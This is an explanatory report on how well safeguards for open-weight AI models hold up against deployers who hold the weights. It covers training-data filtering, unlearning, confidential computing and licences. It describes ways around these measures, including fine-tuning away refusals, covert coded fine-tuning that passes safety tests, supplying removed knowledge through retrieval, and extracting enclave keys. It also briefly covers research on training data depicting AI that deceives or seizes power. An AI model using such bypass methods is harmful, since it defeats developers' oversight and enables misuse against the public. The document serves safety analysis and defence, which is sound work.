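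The researchers compared six ways of spotting harmful documents. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document worked best on a set of labelled examples, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. They chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, that did almost as well.

Having Sonnet recheck the documents that the small model flagged made the filter useless. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. The labelled examples may explain this. Language models had written all of them, and real web pages look different, so a classifier's score on the examples was a poor guide to how well it would filter.

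With the best filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score:

*(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%*

Both ways of stating the result are correct, but the unfiltered model already scored close to chance. A drop of 2.9 points from such a low score is weak evidence of how the filter would affect a model that scores 80%.

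At the threshold above, the researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Stricter thresholds removed more of the dangerous knowledge but also weakened the model, mainly in chemistry and biology. This is unsurprising because a paper on how a virus enters a cell is also useful to a vaccine designer.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning restores the filtered knowledge and left that to future work. Their study therefore supports filtering as a way to make a model less knowledgeable with little downside, but it provides no evidence that filtering withstands a deployer who has the weights.

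### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer that has already spent millions on a model. Unlearning is much cheaper, but a little fine-tuning usually reverses it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get some of the benefit of filtering from a finished model.

They began with an experiment that helps explain why unlearning fails. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned it and the English-only model on Korean, it learned the language much faster. A model with random starting weights, trained to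 imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

The imitator's old weights still held useful information about Korean that its outputs did not show. This suggests unlearning the subject first, then training a fresh model to copy the unlearned model's outputs. This kind of copying is called distillation, and developers often do it anyway to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. The fresh model learns the unlearned model's behavior without inheriting the knowledge still hidden in its weights.

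Training a fresh copy from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

*new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise*

Here α sets how much of the old model is removed, and β sets the size of the noise. When α is 0 the model is unchanged, and when both are 1 only noise is left. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α made the missing knowledge harder to restore but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. The developer also had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

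These results come from models with about 100 million parameters that were trained to forget Korean or multiplication, and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps. The method worked less well on a real 2-billion-parameter model and the WMDP tests. It made unlearning harder to reverse, but the model lost nearly 5 points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training, since they could train on only a tiny fraction of the text that the original developer had used. A large developer could check this fairly easily, and one that plans to distil its model anyway would lose little by unlearning first.

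### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Deep Ignorance tested a single size of model. In 2026 several groups trained series of models to see how filtering changes as they grow.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed whole documents from the training data for some models and only the medical words and phrases for others. Token-level filtering lets a developer keep the rest of a history article that contains one paragraph on surgery, and it did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

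They measured the effect by how little training an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's computation when they had removed documents, and one seven-thousandth when they had removed tokens. Both effects grew with model size.

The 7,000 figure describes how ignorant the model is before anyone tampers with it, not how much more effort a deployer needs to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had gone through unlearning. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found.

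Token filtering did not make it harder to teach the model to refuse, even though the model knew less about what it should decline. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model had trouble distinguishing medical questions from ordinary requests.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics out of the pretraining data for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects, but not on other subjects. They also regained less performance on the removed subjects after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. However, the number of tokens was the same for every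 model size, and a deployer could retrain a larger model on more text.

Their study also shows that filtering depends heavily on the labels. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the filter let the unlabelled half through, and the filtered model knew as much about the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. They propose giving each sensitive subject its own small module in the network and steering what the model learns about that subject into the module, which the developer can delete before release. With half the labels missing, this design lowered the figure from 85% to 60%, apparently because unlabelled documents on a subject also tended to update its module.

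The design could suit a developer whose customers are not equally trustworthy. One training run produces a version with the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and a version without it for everyone else, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) had tested a similar method on a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, about the same as after filtering (85 to 92 million) and seven times as many as after unlearning.

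#### Adding suppression to filtering

Glarou and Jaggi put the removed documents to use. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. In simplified form:

*ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the error on permitted text)*

*suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · (gradient of the error on medical text)*

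where η is the size of an ordinary step and c, usually 5, makes the suppression step larger. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that each model then needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
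| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone. It had almost no effect on the model's general predictions and made its biology predictions slightly worse than filtering alone did. The advantage grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting (c = 3) for the largest model. But 2 million tokens is still only about twenty novels' worth of text, and fine-tuning a model this small on it would cost a few cents.

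The column for document filtering is less encouraging, because the number of tokens needed did not rise as the models grew, and if anything it fell. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more data as well as more computation to recover. The two trends are hard to compare because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, whereas Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more.

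Filtering seems to leave a wider gap in larger models. In the protein study, growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved a filtered model's predictions about viral mutations only 36% as much as it improved an unfiltered model's, compared with 99% for other proteins. Whether the gap also becomes harder to close is unsettled. Estimates of how much training language models need to close it range from 0.1 million to about 300 million tokens, largely because the studies removed different subjects and defined recovery differently.

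These models are all small by current standards. An experiment at the scale of GLM-5.3 would mean training a frontier model twice, which only a few companies can afford. Several of these companies have mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune (2025) that the companies keep quiet because of competition and concern over copyright. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said.

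## What filtering cannot keep from a deployer

A deployer may not need to fine-tune a language model to restore knowledge that filtering removed, because the model can also use facts it reads in the prompt. Fine-tuning is slower and requires a training run and a collection of documents good enough to learn from.

### Facts the deployer supplies

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained on data with risky biology filtered out. They prepared 1,000 questions, each answerable from a particular passage. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question and had to rely on its training. In the open-book version, it also saw the passage, and the filtered models answered well.

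The filter worked as intended, but the models could still use the filtered information when it appeared in a passage they were given. Using a passage requires only the ability to read and reason, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted their filtered models to do both as well as unfiltered ones.

Far more deployers can give a model facts than can fine-tune it. A customer who controls only the system prompt can paste a scientific paper into it. On the developer's service, a classifier can scan the paper and block the exchange. A company that runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifier and connect the model to a search tool, which retrieves papers without anyone pasting them in.

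Context windows are rarely too small any more. AsiaOne reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in 1 million tokens at once, roughly ten novels. The 24,500 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning would not fit, so somebody, or the model itself, would still have to pick the useful ones.

In the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues gave each model the passage that contained the answer, so the models didn't have to find it. A company searching the literature will also find papers that are irrelevant, outdated or wrong, and a model with no background in the subject is poorly equipped to judge between them. A filtered model with a search tool is therefore probably a worse assistant than an unfiltered model with the same tool, though the test doesn't measure how much worse. But the tested models were small and not trained to hold a conversation or carry out tasks, so a current model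 would probably get more out of the same passage.

#### Why a searcher might still want the model

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues argued in reply to this problem that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly. If the paper with the dangerous fact is already on the deployer's screen, a model that repeats the fact adds little.

That argument is good for chatbots but much weaker for agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, withdrew it in autumn 2026 for this reason. He knows how to program, he wrote, and still gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. He thinks he based his view of the danger too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025.

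An agent is useful even to someone who already has the facts. It can look for papers, compare them, write a plan, and try something else when it notices a step has failed. Filtering makes the model worse at judging the papers but leaves most of its other abilities intact.

O'Brien also thinks the paper was too optimistic about filtering. He thinks it should have given more weight to the ways around the filter and presented filtering as a real advance that is still not enough for open-weight models. He now wants developers to find ways to make models that cannot learn a dangerous subject, or reason about it when someone supplies the text. He expects this to take new science, not just more of the existing methods. The poor record of tamper-resistant training suggests he is right about the difficulty.

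His change of mind may go too far for biology. His example comes from machine learning, where an agent can run an experiment, read the result and correct a mistake entirely on a computer. Laboratory work needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and an error may not show up for days. An agent can advise on such work but can't do all of it. The 2025 argument therefore still holds to some extent where the dangerous steps are physical, but it hardly applies to cybersecurity, where an agent can do the whole job on a computer.

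### Working out what was removed

Critics of filtering argue that a very capable model might derive dangerous knowledge by reasoning from general science, even if no document in its training data described it, because weapons obey the same physics and chemistry as everything else. To rule that out, a developer would have to remove the general science or weaken the model's reasoning, and few people would want the resulting model.

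During training, a model could piece together a filtered-out fact from scattered hints, so that the fact ends up in its weights anyway. It could also work the fact out when someone asks, by reasoning step by step.

The best-known evidence for the first possibility is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code number. The model identified that city as Paris and answered other questions about it without first reasoning in writing. GPT-4 was better at such tasks than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on more complicated problems.

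The models in that study had already been trained on a great deal of information about Paris, so they only had to match a code number to the city. A deployer who wants a laboratory procedure needs the model to produce something absent from its training data, which is harder.

Experiments on filtered models have so far found little sign that they reconstruct the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. It should shrink if larger models were good at filling in missing subjects. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without one family of viruses could not make up for the missing data with data on other families. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance stayed above chance on the cleaned multiple-choice questions, but test-taking tricks could explain that.

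These results are only mildly reassuring. The language models had fewer than 7 billion parameters, and the tests mostly measured how well they predicted text or picked an answer immediately. Current models are hundreds of times larger and can work on a problem for hours, checking their work as they go. The second kind of reconstruction depends on that ability. Testing it would require a frontier model that had never learned some subject, which could be a harmless one.

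How much a model can derive also depends on what information was filtered out. One of the sample questions that O'Brien and colleagues print from WMDP-Bio asks what researchers observed in a particular virus experiment. A model cannot work that out by reasoning alone, because the experiment could have turned out differently. Another question asks for a challenge in working with large viruses and a possible solution, and a model with a good grasp of ordinary molecular biology might well think of an answer.

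Filtering should therefore work best on experimental results, especially those that few people have published. It should work least well on software, because any sufficiently skilled reader can find a flaw by reading the code.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Some developers have also removed insults, threats and other harmful text from training data to try to make models better behaved. This has worked less well than removing knowledge.

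In *Safety Pretraining*, Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and trained small models on different selections of it. Leaving out the harmful text was not enough to make a model reliably safe. They got their best results by adding material: harmful passages rewritten to put them in context, examples of refusals, and harmful text tagged so that the model could learn to recognise and avoid it. The full set of measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%.

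In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) found that removing toxic text could be counterproductive. They mixed posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, into otherwise clean training text. The resulting models were more toxic at first, but they had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress by adjusting their activations as they generated text. After this adjustment, a model trained with about a tenth of its data from 4chan was less toxic than one trained on clean text alone and adjusted in the same way.

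Training a model on toxic text and then applying a correction is useful to a developer running its own model. It is little help against an adversarial deployer, who can leave out the correction and use a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. Training on clean text would be only slightly better against such a deployer, because the model can still learn to be abusive from a few examples.

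Toxic training text also has a legitimate use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained without it wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. A company building a moderation tool would have reason to prefer the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with their own. They propose that filtering can prevent behaviour that depends on precise knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory technique, but does much less about general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests.

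Filtering is plausibly better at removing technical knowledge than tendencies such as rudeness. A technical fact may appear in a few hundred documents, and removing them removes most of what the model could have learned about it. Rudeness appears in novels, film scripts, court records and football forums, and no filter will find it all. Tendencies are also easier for a deployer to restore. A deployer can ask for abuse in a sentence but can't convey months of laboratory technique in one, and as few as ten harmful examples have removed the refusals of small models.

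One way to apply the distinction is to ask how much information a deployer would have to supply to restore what the filter removed. Filtering will not stop a deployer who can restore it with a short instruction.

#### A tendency that did depend on the data

The distinction is less clear when the tendency concerns AI itself. Training data contains many stories and essays in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced how often they chose the bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but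 did not erase them.

Pretraining data can shape a model's tendencies quite strongly, so we can't distinguish knowledge from tendencies by saying that only knowledge comes from the data. But the largest improvement in the study came from teaching the model what to do, not from withholding something from it. What the model learned this way is in its weights, so a deployer can train against it just as they can train against refusals. The study shows that the effect persists through ordinary training by a developer who wants a helpful assistant, which is a much easier test than training by a deployer who wants the opposite.

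I think the distinction between knowledge and tendencies is still useful as advice about deployers who have the weights. A developer can withhold knowledge from these deployers, at least for a while, but can only hope that they don't change the good tendencies it gave the model.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

Some dangerous abilities are skills rather than facts or tendencies. Breaking into software, for example, draws on much of what makes a good programmer. Someone repairing a flaw has to find it, understand how the program fails, and often trigger the failure to check that the repair works. An attacker does most of the same things. A developer can remove articles on how to exploit flaws from the training data, but it wants the model to learn nearly everything else involved.

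In 2025 O'Brien expected it to be hard to filter out offensive skills without harming other software engineering skills, though he had once expected the same of biology. Moonshot has since tried such filtering on a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published a comparison with an unfiltered version when it announced the model in October 2026.

#### What Moonshot filtered

Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training follows the main part of pretraining and uses more specialised text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming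 tasks.

Filtering the data used in post-training differs from filtering a model's data from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", with far more computing power spent on reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Training therefore started from K3, which had presumably already learned a good deal about security.

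Moonshot's comparison is evidence about filtering late in training, but it doesn't establish what would have happened if the company had also filtered K3's pretraining data.

#### What the filter achieved

Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must exploit the flaw to run code of its choice. The programs include the Linux kernel, and their usual protections stay on. The model gets three attempts at each task.

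The version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The older K3 solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore took away about a sixth of what the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one:

*(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%*

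The same result looks better when expressed as failures, because the share of tasks the model could not solve doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. That is a real benefit to a defender whose software happens to be in one of the additional tasks the model fails.

But a deployer with the weights can make more than three attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the filtered model, which fails 19% of the time in three attempts, would fail about 11% of the time in four and 6% in five. Two extra attempts would more than make up for the filter. This calculation probably understates the filter's value, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the filtered model may never solve some of them. But extra attempts take little compute compared with retraining a model of this size.

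Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a weaker commitment than promising a harmless model. According to Maier, it maintains that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. This argument is reasonable because defenders need much the same skill as attackers, but it is also a reason to leave most of that skill in the model.

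#### What outsiders found

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro before Moonshot had released the weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares K3.1 Pro's scores with those of K3.

| Test by Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (several security tests combined) | 41% | 64% |
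| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming and other work at a command line) | 13% | 67% |

These scores show that security skills rose a great deal despite the filter, at the same time as general programming skills. One would expect this if security skills come mostly from general programming skills. The scores don't isolate the effect of filtering, because Artificial Analysis had no unfiltered version to test.

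Whether K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, seems to depend on the test. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored lower than the DeepSeek model, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. On the Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro scored 7 points higher than a version of the same DeepSeek model.

The most informative outside result came in December 2026, after the weights had been released. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, with stronger defences than earlier ranges. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and neither model completed the hardest range. No open-weight model had previously reached this level.

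In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on such tasks. The new results suggest that this gap has roughly held, and they are consistent with Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro doesn't move the overall frontier. But many deployers who might misuse a model can't easily do so through a closed service. They depend on models they can download, and K3.1 Pro is considerably more capable than the best of those available before.

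O'Brien considers the results of Moonshot's filtering weak and worries that headlines about reduced hacking ability hide this. The numbers support his view, though Moonshot deserves credit for publishing them. Few other developers have released a comparison of the same large model with and without filtering, and if Moonshot hadn't, nobody outside the company would know how small the effect was.

The filtering may still have been worth doing. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Moonshot's run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, so filtering can't have severely damaged its general programming ability. A developer that filtered security material from the beginning might achieve more. Roland and colleagues did this, but their models were too small to show how it would affect a skill like this one.

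### Filters that miss their target

Even when a filter targets knowledge, it works only if it removes enough of the right documents. Wallace and colleagues reported, for example, that filtering the pretraining data for OpenAI's gpt-oss did little.

This is hard to reconcile with Deep Ignorance, which found a clear effect from a fairly simple filter. One likely reason is that the strong filter in Deep Ignorance removed a larger share of the relevant material. It threw out many harmless documents along with the risky ones, while OpenAI only halved several of its biology datasets. Removing half of the material can leave most of the knowledge in place, as Roland and colleagues found when half of their labels were missing.

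The models also differ in ability. Those in Deep Ignorance had modest abilities, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out. A stronger model may learn more from the few documents the filter misses and work out more from the rest. If so, results from small research models will tend to overstate how well filtering works on stronger ones. The evidence from gpt-oss fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because OpenAI's filter also differed.

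OpenAI did not rely on the filter when it decided to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and gave it a web browser for the biology tasks. This covered two of the ways around a filter at once, since the model could relearn the subject and look up what it still lacked. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do.

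That kind of test is more useful to a developer than a count of the documents its filter removed, because it measures what a determined deployer could get out of the finished model, regardless of what the filter missed. A reassuring result can still become outdated. The judgement that gpt-oss was safe to release depended on its limited ability, and developers have since published far more capable models.

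Developers have also filtered training data for models outside language. Evo 2's developers trained the genome model without the viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but outside researchers restored some of the missing predictive ability by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. In 2022, Stability AI trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 largely without sexual images, but the filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and within weeks the company released a new version with a looser filter.

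## Keeping safeguards out of the deployer's reach

A deployer who holds a model's weights can leave out the filter, train away the refusals and teach the model at least some of what its developer removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues want more research on safeguards that can be released with the weights, but accept that the methods that developers of closed models rely on give no reliable assurance once anyone can download the model. If no safeguard released with the weights will last, safety has to depend on who holds them.

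Developers can let people use a model without handing it over in several ways. Each shifts some power from the deployer to the developer, and each leaves someone worse off in some way.

### Serving the model from the developer's side

The simplest arrangement is hosted access, in which the deployer sends text to the developer's service and gets text back. The developer can run the classifiers, check who its customers are and withdraw a faulty model. The deployer can still try to jailbreak the model but can't retrain it or switch off the safeguards.

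Hosting works only while the weights stay secret, because a thief who copies them has everything that a downloader of an open-weight model has. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a five-level scale for weight security from the research organisation RAND. The top two levels are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions and state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations.

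The developer's servers also often belong to someone else. By November 2025, Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and using several makes of chip. As elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A developer can let customers adapt a hosted model without giving them the weights. The developer can screen the examples they upload, cap the amount of training, test the finished model before anyone uses it, and run a classifier on its answers afterwards.

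Screening alone has a poor record, as the cheap removal of refusals through commercial services showed. Testing the fine-tuned model can also fail. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless but together taught it to handle harmful requests written in a code. The model acted on such requests 99% of the time, yet it passed safety tests written in ordinary language. Xander Davies and colleagues argued in 2025 that any defence that judges examples and requests one at a time has a basic limit, because a customer can spread harmful information across exchanges that are each innocent.

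The developer therefore has to look for patterns across everything a customer uploads and asks. This is expensive, and customers with confidential data may object. But even if the developer discovers the trick late, it can still delete the altered model, which it couldn't do if the model were stored on someone else's disk.

### Staged release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can stage the release by first offering the model as a service or to a small group. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans before the weights are public.

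The period when a model is available only as a service has to be long enough to learn about its risks, and the developer has to be willing to withhold the weights. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the service. Government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated network, but Moonshot still published the weights.

A closed model can also be released in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies before releasing the model outside the company. Defenders could start repairing software before a wider group had the same tool.

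*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing weights in tiers, with public release only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also favours stricter conditions for more advanced models, and suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. With verification, the developer knows who received the weights, but one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make them public.

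### Weights the deployer can run but not read

Confidential computing is a way to run a model when the customer will not send its data to the developer and the developer will not share its weights. The deployer has the machine, but the model runs in a sealed part of it called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware hides the enclave's memory even from the machine's operating system and disables the debugging tools that an administrator could use to look inside.

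Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployment on a customer's premises, without sharing the model with the customer, as one use of the technology. They are mainly concerned with secrecy, but the same design could hold a deployer to a filter, because the developer decides which software may open the weights. The process relies on attestation, a signed proof from the hardware of what software it is running:

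1. The developer approves a software package that contains the program for serving the model, the classifier and any fixed system prompt. It records the package's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. It then encrypts the weights and sends them to the deployer.
2. The deployer starts the machine. As each layer of software loads, from the start-up code to the model server, the hardware records a hash of it.
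3. The enclave creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the recorded hashes and the public key, using a secret that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved package. The graphics processor, which does most of the model's arithmetic, may have to supply evidence of its own.
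5. If everything matches, the key server locks the decryption key for the weights with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can open it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and begins answering requests, passing each one through the classifier.

If a deployer deletes the classifier, the hash changes and the key server does not send the key. The classifier has to run inside the enclave with the model, because a deployer could bypass one that ran outside.

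Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the customer also checks the enclave before the weights are unlocked. A hospital could confirm that the software does not copy its records, and the developer could confirm that the filter is there, without either having to trust the other.

#### What companies have built

Much of this already exists. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer some form of confidential computing in their clouds, and Nvidia's H100 processor supports it directly. In March 2026 the cloud company Corvex launched a product that keeps weights encrypted in graphics memory and inaccessible to the infrastructure provider, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*. The developer Cohere documents a system that checks evidence from both the main processor and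 the graphics processor against the manufacturers' records and an approved policy. But support is uneven, and elsiejang1 notes that Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing.

These products keep model weights or customers' data confidential. Forcing an unwilling deployer to use a filter is harder, because the deployer then has a reason to attack a machine in its own building.

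*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to a single device so that a copied file would not run on any other.

#### What attestation still assumes

Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If its signing keys leak, an attacker can forge an attestation for a machine with no protection.

The hardware also has to resist attacks by its owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported that, with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they had extracted secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD server processors. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations. A data centre's physical security gives cloud customers some protection from such attacks, but a developer that ships encrypted weights to an adversarial deployer has no such protection. A single successful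 attack would expose the weights permanently.

The approved software must also be sound. Attestation proves that the classifier is running, but a jailbreak that gets past the classifier works just as well inside an enclave. If the developer discovers a serious flaw, it can refuse to issue keys to the old version, but an enclave that already has its key will keep running. Requiring enclaves to renew their keys regularly would fix this. It would also let the developer shut the model down remotely, which some customers would never accept.

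Developers have tried to do without the special hardware by publishing the weights in a disguised form that people can run but not easily copy or misuse. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang et al., 2025) examined a prominent scheme, TaylorMLP, and found that an attacker could extract the hidden parameters. The paper attributes this to a lack of rigorous definitions of security across such schemes. For now, hardware looks like the more serious option, despite its weaknesses.

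### Contracts and licences

A contract can forbid uses that no filter can detect. For example, it can let a deployer use a model to analyse foreign intelligence but not for domestic surveillance, even when the two uses involve nearly identical requests. But the contract works only if the developer learns of a breach and can make the deployer stop.

Licence terms are hardest to enforce for open-weight models, because a developer whose model has millions of downloads doesn't know who most of the deployers are. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a military tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use, but the company had little means of enforcing them.

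Licences are easier to enforce against commercial hosting companies, which can be identified and have assets and customers to lose. A developer could require every company that sells access to its model to run a filter, and could check compliance by using the service. This would protect small firms that accept whatever their host provides, but it would not stop a criminal with a private copy.

#### Anthropic and the Department of War

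The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how far a contract can bind a customer more powerful than the developer. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The argument was partly about who could change the model. In a memorandum supporting the department's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and raised the possibility of hidden backdoors. Anthropic denied having any such power. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company said in a court filing that it had no "kill switch" after deployment.

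The district court in California found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could have interfered with a copy it could not access. Anthropic couldn't patch the model like ordinary software. It had to train a replacement, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. By August the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

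The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law and was more concerned with the next version of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also held that, under this law, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented. In her view, the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

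The two courts reached opposite results, but their descriptions of who controlled what are compatible. Anthropic had no control over the copy already in use. It could decide how to train the next one, and the department could decide whether to install it. Anthropic's control over training did not let it enforce its two bans on a model it could not observe, so the bans depended on the contract.

The department's strongest response was to change suppliers. MeriTalk reported that the department had completed roughly two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology by June 2026, and the California ruling did not require it to return. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed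 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in November.

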